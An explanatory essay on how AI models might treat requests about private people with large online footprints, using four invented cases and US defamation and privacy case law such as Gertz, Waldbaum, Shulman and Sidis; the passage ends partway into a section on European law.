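# How AI models should treat requests about private people who are widely visible online

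## Private people with a large online presence

Many people who hold no office and have never sought a public career now have a substantial record online. Some built it over years of posts, videos or code, while others acquired it suddenly when a stranger filmed them or a newspaper named them in connection with a crime. AI models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can search the web and draw on much of this record when a user asks about someone by name, and they can also generate images and speech. So the companies that build these models have to decide what a model should say about such people, whether it should depict or imitate them, and how much information about them it should compile.

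A model should explain how a senator voted, and it should not give a stranger the home address of an unknown person. Requests about people between these extremes are harder, because the usual rule of thumb (public information about public people is acceptable to share) doesn't distinguish between facts that a developer needs to treat separately.

### Footprint, attention and role

A person's *footprint* is everything that can be found about them online, whoever published it. *Attention* is how many people know of them. A *public role* is an office, job or chosen activity that gives others a legitimate interest in how the person conducts it. A film star or head of government has a large footprint, a lot of attention and a public role, so it is easy to treat any one of these as evidence of the others.

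A public role, a large online footprint and public attention do not always occur together. A county food-safety inspector has a public role but perhaps only two lines on a council website. A man who has written a daily blog for forty readers since 2011 has a large footprint but gets almost no attention. People can also attract attention without having a public role. *How to survive a public faming* is a researcher's study of her own case. She won a television trivia show with an answer that delighted people online, and strangers made a meme of her. She calls this "public faming", the approving counterpart of public shaming, and argues that the person at the centre consents to neither. Visibility has also become separate from reputation, according to *Learning to Like the Likes and the Hate* (2026), an ethnography of people who go viral. A view count does not show whether viewers admired or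 despised what they saw.

A person's online footprint, the attention they receive and their public role matter in different ways. The footprint determines how much a model could repeat and how much a user could learn from seeing it combined. Attention affects how many people will ask about the person, and in what mood. Only a public role gives strangers a claim to an answer, and only about how the person carries out that role. They have a claim to know about an inspector's closure orders, for example, but not about her divorce. A *semi-public person* is someone with a large footprint and either no public role or a role confined to one narrow matter. The term does not correspond exactly to the categories courts use, the best known of which is "public figure".

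### Four invented people

The shopper quarrelled with another customer over a place in a queue. Somebody filmed the worst forty seconds and posted the clip, which has had 40 million views. Commenters worked out her name and then her employer. Until that day, her online presence was a locked account and an old running-club result. Although she chose to lose her temper in public, she chose none of what followed, and she has no public role.

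Viewers quite often succeed in identifying a stranger. In *TikTok, Do Your Thing*, Gilbert, Wei and Kotut (2025) collected 60 videos in which TikTok users had filmed someone attractive in public and asked viewers who it was. Viewers identified 19 people, a worrying success rate given that the median video had 445,000 views, about a ninetieth of the shopper's audience. Some of these identifications may have been wrong, because Gilbert and colleagues counted agreement among several commenters on a name or account as one sign of success. Among 1,901 top-ranked comments, 883 supported the search and 310 disapproved, but these were romantic appeals, and commenters may be less supportive of a search that follows a quarrel.

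*女子被误认成冲突事件当事人，主页被挂出后遭持续网暴* (2026), in the Hunan newspaper 潇湘晨报, describes a case of mistaken identity in China in October 2026. It began with a clip of a woman and a man arguing outside a restaurant toilet because she had opened the door without knocking and he had not locked it. A commenter posted a screenshot of a different woman's profile and said that she was the one in the video. The comment got over 5,000 likes, the woman received more than a hundred abusive messages, and the platform rejected repeated reports from her and her friends. She eventually published a video pointing out that she had short hair and a fringe, while the woman in the clip had long hair and no fringe, and she went to the police. The person who had uploaded the clip told reporters that they had looked for the comment to delete it but could not find it among so many. A model that read that comment section could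 easily have repeated the wrong name, with 5,000 likes as apparent corroboration.

The consequences of being named are less well documented than notorious cases suggest. Macharia (2018), in *The Role of Information Communication Technologies (ICTs) in Shaping Identity Threats*, traced 50 viral stories and reports that the people whose conduct set them off frequently lost their jobs or rank. *Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments* lists unemployment and suicide among the known consequences. But a sample of viral stories excludes clips that never spread widely, and Muir, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the role of moral, emotional, behavioural, and personality factors*, describe research on online shaming as scarce and knowledge of it as largely anecdotal. The share of people in the shopper's position who lose their jobs is unknown.

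The evidence on why crowds harass people is better. In *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement*, Marwick draws on interviews with 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine platform safety workers to argue that group harassment serves to enforce a social order. Muir and colleagues surveyed 411 people, some of whom saw online shaming as a form of accountability. So a user who asks a model where the shopper works may sincerely believe that justice is on their side, but that sincerity is poor evidence that the answer will do no harm.

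A potter films himself at the wheel and sells bowls to some of his 300,000 followers. He goes by his first name and has never shared his surname or the town he lives in. He worked to build an audience, but he has also clearly chosen to keep those details private. He has a public role, but it covers only his pots, his teaching and how he treats customers.

It would be wrong to treat him as a victim of his own popularity. The content creators in *Learning to Like the Likes and the Hate* called virality pleasurable, even addictive, though it also brought hateful comments from audiences they did not know. Anchorage Daily News' *sorry you went viral* (2022), based on interviews with more than three dozen TikTok creators, focuses on the drawbacks, including angry commenters and audiences that always want more. Many people think these drawbacks simply come with fame. *Online Harassment of Japanese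 Celebrities and Influencers* (2022), a survey of 213 of them, cites an earlier poll in which Japanese internet users tended to regard harassment of famous people as something to accept in return for fame or as unavoidable. That view is somewhat reasonable for criticism of the bowls, but it does not justify revealing his surname, which he withheld from the start. A buyer whose parcel never arrived has a better claim to know who he is than a merely curious follower, but a model will seldom be able to tell them apart.

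The sister lost her brother to murder eight years ago. Reporters named her among the relatives, and she read one short statement outside the court. Their articles still come up first when anyone searches for her. She chose to make the statement, but she was in no condition to consider how it would affect her search results, and any public role it gave her lasted only five minutes.

People in the news are often less unhappy about it than outsiders assume. For *In the Funhouse Mirror*, Palmer (2013) interviewed 83 people named in newspapers, and most concluded that the benefits had outweighed the risks, even when the article contained mistakes. Appearing in the news gave them status. The exceptions were people portrayed as deviants, such as criminals, whose social standing and job prospects suffered badly. The sister belongs to neither group, because the coverage does not stigmatise her and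 she was not there to gain anything.

In *Americans Should Not Fear the Media* (The Saturday Evening Post, 2019), Palmer observed that old articles once sat in basement archives but now come up whenever someone searches a name, possibly forever, so landlords and dates can find them as well as employers. Many interviewees had also received messages from strangers, some kind and some abusive. Relatives can be hurt just by coming across the material. *The experience of online cardiac arrest video use for education and research* quotes a participant who was reading the news about their father's collapse and found a bystander's video of it: "They make his death a viral video basically." Exposure spreads especially widely in criminal cases. Darby's *The Doxing of Jane Doe* (2026) summarises a New Yorker article about a case in which hostile strangers published the personal details of the accused,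 then those of the victim, the person who had exposed the victim, and people with no connection to the case.

The engineer is the least known of the four. For fifteen years he has answered questions on forums, given conference talks and published code that other programmers rely on. In his technical posts, he has also mentioned a house move, a bad knee and a parent's illness. He wrote nearly all of this material himself, but he never chose to make the combined picture of his life public. His public role is limited to the software.

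More attention might help him. In *The Impact of Viral Posts on Visibility and Behavior of Professionals*, Hasan, Cheyre and colleagues (2022) followed 17,157 scientists on Twitter from July 2017 to February 2020. They looked for posts that drew at least 50 retweets and were more than eight standard deviations above the scientist's average over the previous ten weeks, and found 758 scientists with at least one. These scientists gained more followers in the short and long term than similar scientists who never had such a post. Follower counts don't measure abuse, so they don't show whether the attention also brought more of it.

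For private people with a large online presence, the risk comes mostly from arguments with someone who turns hostile. For *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon*, Zhan, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in mainland China whose personal details had been published without their consent. Most of the incidents began with differences of opinion online. One interviewee had remarked that a celebrity looked better in historical costume than in modern dress, and a fan replied "You think I can't find you?" before posting the interviewee's details to a group. The people who published the details were mostly ordinary users, including classmates, customers and former partners. Because everyone in the sample had been exposed, the study cannot show how common exposure is, but hostility towards private people is not rare. ADL, the American anti-hate organisation, reports in *The Trolls Are Organized*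 that 37% of US adults have experienced severe online harassment, a category that includes stalking and physical threats.

### Three kinds of request

Users ask models for answers to questions about these people, depictions of them and dossiers on them. All three kinds of request can be harmless or harmful, and the person's name alone doesn't determine which.

A model should answer a question about when a murder trial ended, because the trial was a public proceeding. But answering a question about where the victim's sister works now would help a stranger turn up at her office.

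A depiction is a generated image, video, voice, character or story that represents a real person. A follower might want a cartoon of the potter carrying an enormous teapot for a thank-you card, which is the kind of picture people have always drawn by hand. But a user who requests realistic footage of the shopper striking the other customer is asking the model to fabricate evidence against her, for an audience of millions who already half believe she did it.

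A dossier is a profile of one person compiled from several sources. If a conference organiser asks for a one-page introduction to the engineer, based on his talks and his code, the result is a dossier, and he would probably be glad of it. Someone who lost an argument with him might ask for everything, including the house move, the parent's illness and the hours at which he usually posts. Each item is already public, but the user gains by having them assembled, which used to take days of tedious work and now takes very little effort.

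The model's information can come from its training, a web search or the user. In training, a model learns from a large body of text and retains some of it in a form that nobody can consult or correct line by line, so it may confuse two people who share a name. The training data probably includes the engineer's writing. The shopper's clip may be newer than that data, in which case the model has information about her only if it searches the web during the conversation and reads the results, including comment sections. Users can also supply material, such as a screenshot or a folder of documents. A user who uploads a photograph of the potter already knows what he looks like but may not know his surname, so a model that supplies it may give them new information.

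### Two ways to get it wrong

A model can violate any standard its developer adopts in two ways. It makes a *wrongful disclosure* when it gives information or a depiction that the standard requires it to withhold, and a *wrongful refusal* when it refuses to give something that the standard requires it to provide.

A wrongful disclosure harms someone outside the conversation. The shopper does not know that anyone asked about her, so she cannot object or point out a mistake, and if the model names the wrong woman, it harms someone who had no part in the story. The disclosure is also hard to reverse, since others can copy and repost an address once it is out. Zhan and colleagues review earlier research that separates the immediate harms of exposure, such as threats and harassment, from a lasting sense of vulnerability that leads people to police their own behaviour online.

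A wrongful refusal harms the user first. The organiser has no speaker introduction, and the buyer cannot find out whether the potter's other customers had the same trouble. Sometimes the user is also the semi-public person. If the murder victim's sister asks for help with a letter asking a newspaper to remove her name from an eight-year-old article, a model that refuses because she is a victim's relative fails the person its caution was meant to protect. The woman in the Chinese case needed as many people as possible to hear that she was not in the video, and a model that declined to discuss the clip would not have helped her. The engineer also loses something if a model will not say who wrote the code that people depend on, because he put his name on it so that they would know.

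Developers are likely to hear much more about refusals than about disclosures. A user who is refused knows it and can complain immediately, whereas the subject of a disclosure may never learn that a model was involved. A company that tuned its model based on the number of complaints would therefore make it more likely to disclose personal information, and most of the people harmed would not be the company's customers.

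## Who counts as a public figure in law

Since the 1960s, American courts have distinguished public figures from private ones to decide how much fault a person must prove to win a defamation case. AI developers might borrow this distinction, but courts drew it for that narrow purpose. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A private person who sues usually has to show that the publisher was negligent and should have known the statement was false. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which, despite its name, has nothing to do with spite. It means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

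Public figure status matters only when someone has published a falsehood. A judge who calls an actress a public figure has not given anyone permission to publish her address or medical records, because courts deal with true but private facts under separate rules. In everyday speech, though, "she's a public figure" often means that it is acceptable to publish anything about her, and a model could easily learn that usage from its training data.

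### The Gertz categories

The Supreme Court introduced the actual malice rule for public officials in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), because people who criticise the government would censor themselves if every factual slip could lead to a lawsuit. Three years later it extended the rule to public figures outside government, including a university football coach whom a magazine had accused of fixing a game. In 1971 some of the justices wanted to apply it to any matter of public interest, which would have given a private person in the news the same burden of proof as a senator.

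The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) still supplies the categories of public and private figures in American defamation law. Elmer Gertz was a lawyer for the family of a youth whom a Chicago policeman had killed. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called him a Leninist and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The magazine's managing editor had checked none of this. Gertz had written books and served in civic groups, but no prospective juror had heard of him, and he had never discussed the case with the press. The Court held that he was a private figure.

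The Court described three kinds of public figure and treated everyone else as private. An *all-purpose* public figure is so famous or influential that the status covers every part of their life. A *limited-purpose* public figure has entered a particular public controversy, usually to influence its outcome, and is a public figure only on that subject. An *involuntary* public figure gets the status without any purposeful action, which the Court thought possible in theory but "exceedingly rare".

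The Court gave two reasons for treating these groups differently. Public figures usually have better access to the media, so they can answer a lie without going to court, although the Court admitted that a rebuttal seldom undoes the harm. It gave more weight to assumption of risk. Unlike private people, those who seek office or push their way into public debates have accepted closer scrutiny, or at least the media may assume they have.

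To win, a public figure must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and carelessness is not enough. In Gertz's case, the appeals court found that an editor who knew nothing about Gertz and made no checks had not been reckless. A private figure can win by proving whatever lower degree of fault the state requires. But without proof of actual malice, they can recover damages only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and distress, and not punitive damages.

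### How a court works through a case

The Gertz decision gave lower courts descriptions of public figures but no real method for recognising one. Judge Tamm (1980), in *Eric Waldbaum, Appellant, v. Fairchild Publications, Inc*, supplied a method that courts still use. Eric Waldbaum had been president of the second-largest consumer cooperative in the country, where he campaigned for supermarkets to show unit prices and put readable dates on food. When the board dismissed him in 1976, a trade paper reported that the cooperative had been losing money. He sued, saying the report was false, but admitted he could not prove actual malice, so the case depended on whether he was a public figure.

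The court starts with the facts before the disputed statement appeared: how well known the person was, what the press had written, what the person had said and done, and whether they had avoided attention. It judges these facts as a reasonable person would, regardless of what the publisher believed. If the person is a celebrity whose name is a "household word", they are an all-purpose public figure and the inquiry ends. Otherwise the court takes three steps.

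1. It isolates the public controversy. There must have been a real dispute that people were already discussing, with an outcome that would affect people outside it. Judges may not ask whether the public ought to care.
2. It examines the person's part in that controversy. They must have been trying to influence the outcome, or have held a position from which they could realistically be expected to. A trivial or tangential part is not enough.
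3. It checks whether the false statement was germane to that part.

Someone who meets all three conditions is a limited-purpose public figure for that statement. Otherwise, they are a private figure. Waldbaum lost his case after the court found that he met all three. He had held press conferences and promoted his policies across the industry, and the cooperative's finances were evidence of whether those policies worked. Tamm noted that merely being an executive of a prominent company would not have been enough.

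A person can meet the second condition without campaigning for anything. In Lohrenz v. Donnelly (2003), the D.C. Circuit held that a woman who had chosen to fly combat jets took a prominent place in the controversy over female combat pilots when she "suited up".

### Why attention is not enough

Three U.S. Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s keep the limited-purpose category from including everyone who appears in the news. *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976) concerned a woman whose divorce from a tyre heir had attracted heavy press coverage. Time magazine wrongly reported that the divorce court had found her guilty of adultery. The Florida courts had called the divorce a "cause célèbre", and she had held a few press conferences, but the justices still treated her as a private person. They reasoned that a dispute that interests the public is not necessarily a public controversy, and that she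 had only been answering reporters' questions.

Hutchinson v. Proxmire (1979) is the most useful of the three cases for thinking about online fame. Senator William Proxmire had mocked the federal funding of Ronald Hutchinson's behavioural research as wasteful by giving it his "Golden Fleece Award". When Hutchinson sued, the defence argued that he was a public figure, partly because newspapers had printed his response to the award. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that this access to the press came after the attack. It said that people accused of defamation "cannot, by their own conduct, create their own defense", and that a chance to respond is not the "regular and continuing access to the media" that public figures have.

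Without that rule, an online accuser with a big enough audience could make someone notorious and then cite that notoriety in court. Romano Law's *When Online Accusations Go Too Far* describes a $10 million verdict against a tarot-reading influencer who repeatedly and falsely claimed on TikTok that a University of Idaho professor had orchestrated the murders of students.

Wolston v. Reader's Digest, also decided in 1979, concerned a man who had ignored a grand jury subpoena in 1958, during an investigation of Soviet spies. Fifteen newspaper stories covered this over six weeks, and in 1974 a book falsely listed him as a Soviet agent. Although he had known that ignoring the subpoena might bring publicity, the U.S. Supreme Court said that he had been "dragged unwillingly" into the controversy and that newsworthiness was not enough to make him a public figure. It also refused to treat people convicted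 of crimes as public figures automatically, since that would create an "open season" on them.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Marshall, would have decided the case on a simpler ground. He thought that even if Wolston had been a public figure in 1958, sixteen years of obscurity had made him private again, because he could no longer command the attention of the press and had deliberately tried to leave public life. The majority left that question open. The murder victim's sister, who read one statement outside a court eight years ago, was probably never a public figure. If that statement did make her one, she could use Blackmun's argument to claim that she is private again.

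Under these decisions, few people can count as involuntary public figures. *The Involuntary Public Figure Class of Gertz v. Robert Welch* argues that courts should abolish the category.

### The shopper and the potter

Suppose a commenter falsely writes that the shopper was convicted of assault, and she sues. She was unknown before the clip, but it had tens of millions of views by the time of the comment. If the person who posted the clip had defamed her in the caption, the Hutchinson rule would stop them from relying on the fame their own post created. The commenter didn't make her famous, though, and might argue that she was already notorious.

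That argument shouldn't succeed. Many of the people who watched the clip never learned her name, so she is not a household word. The quarrel was over a place in a queue, and its outcome affected nobody outside the shop. Even if the clip set off a serious debate about how customers treat each other, she would be an example in that debate and not a participant. She is a private figure, and she can win if the commenter was negligent. The first Waldbaum step largely decides this case, and it is easy to skip because people would ordinarily call a viral quarrel a "controversy".

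The potter has 300,000 followers and is probably well known among people who like pottery. His name is not a household word, but fame can depend on the audience. In a footnote, Tamm suggested that someone well known in a small community might be a public figure for that part of the readership and private for the rest. He was thinking of places, though a pottery channel's subscribers are also a community of a sort. Under another footnote, which fits the potter better, a person who falls slightly short of general fame and is not involved in any public controversy remains private. So the potter is a private figure, even when the false statement is about his bowls.

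That would change if he made a series of videos urging other potters to stop using a glaze he considered unsafe, and they argued back. People who eat from handmade bowls would have a stake in the outcome, and he would be trying to influence it. If someone falsely claimed that he had faked his glaze tests, he would have to prove actual malice, because the claim is related to the dispute. He would still be a private figure with respect to an unrelated false claim, such as that he had abandoned his children.

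The potter might have a stronger claim to being a private figure because he doesn't give his surname. Cormier (2022) argues that anonymous sources are drawn into a controversy only when they willingly give up their anonymity to influence it. The potter has given up only part of his anonymity, since the videos include his face and first name but not his surname.

### Fame that arrives overnight

Two justices think the whole scheme should be reconsidered. In July 2021 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Shkelzen Berisha, who said a book had falsely linked him to the Albanian mafia. Justice Thomas (2021) dissented in *Shkelzen Berisha v. Guy Lawson, et al* because he finds no basis in the Constitution for the actual malice rule. He also questioned why people who expose themselves to a greater risk of defamation should lose the usual remedy for it.

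Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate dissent is more relevant to semi-public people. He argued that when the Court decided Sullivan, publishing required presses or broadcasting licences, and large outlets employed fact-checkers. Now almost anyone can publish, and "private citizens can become 'public figures' on social media overnight". People can be famous in one segment of the media and unknown in the rest. He cited a 2005 Tennessee ruling that treated a man in the jet ski business as a limited-purpose public figure, partly because he had advertised in an online newsgroup. He added that some lower courts have said people can acquire the status merely by defending themselves against a defamatory statement.

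Gorsuch also cited a fall in trials over media publications, from an average of 27 a year in the 1980s to 3 in 2017 (the Court corrected some of his statistics later that month). This is weak evidence about public-figure status, because the number of trials could have fallen for other reasons, such as more settlements.

One reply, in Mondaq's *Public Figure Status in the Age of Social Media*, is that the problem may lie in how courts apply the public-figure test, not in the actual malice standard. The shopper's case supports this, because courts that follow the Waldbaum steps should find that she is private however many people watched the clip. The rulings that alarmed Gorsuch are also hard to reconcile with Firestone. Still, if courts often misapply the test, someone who has to sue to find out their status can't rely on it.

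The legal scholar Eugene Volokh responded in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justices Thomas and Gorsuch Criticize New York Times v. Sullivan* that he doubted five justices would agree to change the rule. So far they have not. The Court turned down another such request on June 29, 2026, in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, and only Gorsuch joined Thomas's dissent (Thomas, 2026). Change may come more gradually through a new Restatement of defamation and privacy law, an influential summary that judges consult. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* (2025) features a law professor who is helping to draft it.

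The internet has also weakened the argument from access to the media. McKechnie (2014) argues that public figures no longer have much better access to effective communication than anyone else, so the distinction in *Gertz* has lost its justification. But a person who can post a denial may not reach the people who saw the accusation, as the facts of *Elon Musk v. Benjamin Brody*, a Texas Court of Appeals case, illustrate. In June 2023 Twitter users wrongly identified Brody, a California student, as a man unmasked during a brawl between two far-right groups in Oregon. He posted a video denying it, with card receipts and restaurant footage that showed he was in California. The next day Musk replied to a picture from the brawl that one of the men looked like a college student "who wants to join the govt", which matched what users had been saying about Brody.

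Brody sued, and in its 2026 decision the court rejected Musk's argument that Brody was an involuntary public figure, noting that neither the U.S. nor the Texas Supreme Court had ever found anyone to be an involuntary limited-purpose public figure. Brody still lost the appeal, and the court reversed the order that had let his suit go ahead. Musk also argued that Brody's own actions had made him a voluntary public figure. Courts should be very reluctant to count a denial as such an action. Gertz treats answering a lie as the victim's first remedy, and it would be perverse if people lost the protection that private figures have because they used it.

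Other recent rulings depend more on how people used the attention they received. Caleb McGillvary became famous in 2013 as "Kai the Hatchet-Wielding Hitchhiker" after he stopped an attacker, and he later went to prison for an unrelated murder. He sued over a YouTube video about his personality. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kai the Hatchet-Wielding Hitchhiker Loses Yet Another Defamation Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Delaware called him a limited-purpose public figure because he had given interviews to a news programme and a late-night talk show. The judge dismissed the suit partly on that ground and partly because most of the video was opinion. But interviews alone are a weak basis for public-figure status after Firestone, where press conferences were not enough. By contrast, the law professor Turley (2025), in *Smash, Smash, Suh-Mash*, would not have chosen the limited category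 over full public-figure status.

Public-figure status is easier to decide when there is a clear controversy. *Instagram disparagement by alleged competitor isn’t commercial speech* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a ruling that a plaintiff was a limited-purpose public figure in a controversy within the cosmetic surgery industry. The plaintiff in *Holder v. Bobb* had the same status because of her platform and her voluntary involvement in Guyanese politics, according to Midpage's case summary. Laura Loomer, an online political activist, also had to prove actual malice when she sued the comedian Bill Maher over a joke, and she failed to do so, according to CP24's *Judge tosses Laura Loomer’s lawsuit, says Bill Maher joke wasn’t defamation* (2026).

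The categories are still loose enough that lawyers can argue for all of them at once. Hinckley Allen's *When Celebrity Doctors Aren’t Celebrities* describes a July 2025 motion arguing that a doctor with television appearances was an all-purpose public figure or, alternatively, a limited-purpose or involuntary one.

### What a model can borrow

The most useful idea for a model is that a person is public on a particular subject, as the engineer is on his software. The germaneness step applies to one statement at a time. A model could likewise check whether each fact relates to that subject before including it, instead of classifying the engineer once and treating everything about him alike.

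Voluntariness also matters, but the model should consider exactly what the person volunteered for. The potter did not volunteer his surname. The shopper chose to shout at someone, but Wolston also chose to do something he knew might attract publicity, and that did not make him a public figure. A model should also discount attention that an attack created. Nearly everything it finds under the shopper's name will date from after the clip, so if it treats the number of results as a sign of her status, it lets the people who publicised her decide whether she is a public figure.

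A judge, though, rules after publication, on a known statement about a known person, with evidence from both sides. Brody, for example, could produce his receipts. A model has to decide before it discloses anything, often with only the user's account of why they want to know. The person being asked about is absent and, unlike the losing party in a lawsuit, cannot appeal. A model therefore has good reason to require clearer evidence of a public role than a court might accept, particularly before revealing something the user could not easily find.

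The law is also deliberately lenient towards publishers. In Gertz, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that some deserving victims would lose their libel suits so that the press would not be afraid to report on powerful people. That may justify tolerating honest mistakes about a senator, but it does not justify giving out anyone's private details.

The legal categories also don't match the idea of a public role. Without the glaze dispute, the potter would be a private figure in defamation law, but a model that refused requests about the potter for that reason would not help the buyer whose parcel never arrived.

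## Which facts about a person are newsworthy

Defamation law does not apply to true information. American courts instead decide whether the particular fact is *newsworthy*, meaning that the public has a legitimate interest in it. A few facts about a person can be newsworthy even if thousands of others are not.

### The private-facts tort

In most US states, people can sue over the publication of true but private information. The usual definition of this tort, or civil wrong, comes from *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977). The person suing has to show four things:

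1. The defendant gave the information publicity.
2. The information concerned the person's private life.
3. Publicity of that kind would be highly offensive to a reasonable person.
4. The information was not of legitimate concern to the public.

Publicity means telling the public at large, or so many people that the information is practically certain to become public knowledge. A creditor gives a debt publicity by putting a notice about it in his shop window, but not by writing to the debtor's employer. A model's answer to a single user would usually not create liability under this rule, however intimate the answer. The tort is therefore an incomplete guide for a developer, because that user may be the person the subject is hiding from, and the model can give the same answer to everyone else who asks.

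Some courts have relaxed the rule. In *Miller v. Motorola* (1990), a woman said that colleagues had found out about her mastectomy, which she had discussed in confidence with the company's nurse. An Illinois appeals court let her claim go ahead, reasoning that disclosure to a small group can be as damaging as wider disclosure when the person has a special relationship with that group.

Information is not private if it is in an open public record or if the person left it open to public view. In *Gill v. Hearst Publishing* (1953), a couple sued over a magazine photograph of them in an affectionate pose at their ice-cream stand in a Los Angeles market. California's highest court held that the photograph alone gave them no claim, because it only showed a larger public what passers-by could already see. Justice Carter dissented, arguing that people who let a few passers-by see them have not agreed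 to appear before millions of readers. The shopper would probably lose a claim over the clip itself under the majority's view, though Carter's dissent describes her complaint better. The engineer could not sue over the disclosure of his bad knee or his parent's illness either, since he posted about both.

Even highly offensive publicity is lawful if the information is newsworthy, so the difficult cases usually depend on how a court defines that word.

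### How courts decide what is newsworthy

One approach is to treat whatever editors publish as news. The argument is that judges can punish publishers, so they should not also choose what people read. According to the Restatement's commentary, publishers and broadcasters have largely defined news for themselves. But a court that deferred completely to editors would abolish the tort, because editors usually publish what they expect people to read.

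Another approach relies on community *mores*, or shared standards of decency. *Virgil v. Time Inc* (1975) concerned a body surfer known for riding dangerous waves. He had told a Sports Illustrated writer that he ate insects and put out cigarettes in his mouth, then changed his mind about the article. A federal appeals court applied a draft of section 652D, under which publicity loses its protection when it becomes "morbid and sensational prying into private lives for its own sake". The judges refused to treat everything about the surfer as newsworthy just because his surfing was. They reasoned that almost everyone does something that interests the public, so such a rule could expose everyone's private life. The magazine still won when the case went back to the trial judge, who thought the details helped explain the surfer's recklessness in the water.

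Community standards are a poor guide to which facts are newsworthy when someone goes viral, though. If millions of people enjoy watching a stranger's humiliation, a judge could conclude that the community sees nothing wrong with it.

The third approach is to look for a logical link between the fact and the matter of public interest. The leading example is the Supreme Court of California's *Shulman v. Group W Productions, Inc* (1998). Ruth Shulman's car had left a motorway and trapped her underneath. A television cameraman filmed the rescue, and a microphone worn by the flight nurse recorded Shulman saying she wanted to die. She was still in hospital, paralysed, when her son rang to tell her the programme was on.

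In *Shulman v. Group W Productions*, the California Supreme Court held that a fact about a private person caught up in a newsworthy event is newsworthy if it has a logical link to what makes the event newsworthy, unless its intrusiveness is greatly disproportionate to its relevance. A television programme about emergency care had shown Shulman's despair during her rescue. The court found this relevant because part of the nurse's job was to talk to frightened and confused patients. Shulman argued that viewers could have understood the rescue without it, but the court said a fact doesn't have to be necessary to be newsworthy. She lost her private-facts claim, although the court let her sue over how the crew had gathered the material, including by filming inside the rescue helicopter.

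The link test still excludes many facts. The opinion cites a case in which a newspaper revealed that a student-body president was transgender, which had little if any connection with her fitness for the post. It also cites a case in which a court held that a mother's words to her murdered son, spoken over his body in a hospital room, were not a matter of public interest, even though gang violence plainly was.

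This is the most useful of the three tests for a model. Like the germaneness step in defamation law, it applies to one fact at a time and does not depend on how many people are curious. A developer could reasonably require a link without being as generous as the court is to editors in deciding whether one exists.

### William Sidis

The best-known case about a return to private life is *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation* (1940), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. William James Sidis was a famous child prodigy who lectured to distinguished mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies at eleven and graduated from Harvard at sixteen. He then came to hate fame and mathematics, took work as a clerk and tried to conceal who he was.

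In August 1937 the New Yorker published a profile of Sidis in its "Where Are They Now?" series. It described his breakdown, his efforts to avoid recognition, his collection of streetcar transfers, his odd laugh and the untidy room he rented in a shabby part of Boston. Sidis sued for invasion of privacy under the law of five states. He also sued under a New York statute that bars using a person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. The appeals court did not consider his separate libel claim.

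Sidis did not base his privacy claims on anything untrue in the article, and its writer had not been hostile. Judge Charles Clark still called the article "a ruthless exposure of a once public character". He accepted that it had invaded Sidis's privacy by the standards of Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who had proposed a legal right to privacy in 1890.

Sidis still lost, because the court thought the public had a legitimate interest in whether he had achieved the great things expected of him, even though he had avoided attention for years. The court accepted that a publisher could be liable for revelations so intimate and unwarranted that they "outrage the community's notions of decency", but thought that truthful remarks about a public character's dress, speech and habits would usually not meet that standard. His claim under the New York statute failed because a truthful article is not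 a use for trade. The Supreme Court of the United States declined to review the decision in *Sidis v. F-R Publishing Corp* (1940).

The appeals court judged the article as a whole, but some of its facts are much more relevant than others to the question of what became of the prodigy. Sidis's job as a clerk helps to answer that question, but his untidy room adds very little. The court's argument also depends on his unusual promise as a child. A user who wants to know what became of the shopper could try to make the same argument, but the public never expected anything of her, so it has no similar question about her later life.

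### How much time matters

By 1937, 27 years had passed since Sidis became famous, but the court gave that little weight. California's courts were for a time more sympathetic to people with disreputable pasts. In Melvin v. Reid (1931), film-makers had used a former prostitute's real maiden name in a film about her, many years after she had left that life. The appeals court thought using her name was unnecessary and cruel.

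The state's highest court went further in Briscoe v. Reader's Digest (1971). A magazine article about truck hijacking named a man who had committed the crime eleven years earlier and had since lived lawfully. He said that his eleven-year-old daughter and his friends learned of the crime from the article and abandoned him. The court accepted that old crimes remain newsworthy, but said that naming the criminal after so long "usually serves little independent public purpose". It held that a jury could find in his favour.

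The Supreme Court of California greatly weakened that ruling in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004). Steve Gates had pleaded guilty in 1992 to being an accessory after a contract killing and served a prison sentence. He was living quietly and lawfully when a 2001 television documentary about the murder named him and showed his photograph. The court held that he could not sue because the facts disclosed were in public court records. It relied on *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), in which the U.S. Supreme Court had barred states from punishing the accurate publication of open court records. Gates argued that the U.S. Supreme Court's cases all involved recent events, but the California court found nothing in them that made a record's age relevant.

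Gates overruled Briscoe only for facts from public court records. In a footnote, the judges left open whether people could sue over the publication of facts from other sources, and quoted the Restatement's warning that revealing a person's present location and identity "raises a quite different problem" from repeating an old record. This distinction matters for the murder victim's sister because the trial record is still available to anyone writing about her brother's death, but it doesn't include her current workplace.

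The Restatement isn't consistent on this point. One of its illustrations is plainly Sidis under another name, and it treats as lawful an article that disclosed his present whereabouts and job. Perhaps the two passages can be reconciled because the public wanted to know what had become of Sidis, which his present life answered, whereas a reformed criminal's address explains nothing about the crime.

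These rulings also restrict only what a state may punish. Under later Supreme Court decisions, a state generally needs an interest "of the highest order" to punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance. That limit doesn't apply to a developer that tells its model not to name someone, so the developer can keep the distinction in Briscoe even where California's courts cannot.

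### The European balance

European judges weigh privacy against free expression. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and Article 10 protects expression, and neither outranks the other. Public interest in a fact therefore counts heavily in the publisher's favor, but it does not automatically defeat the privacy claim the way newsworthiness does in the United States.

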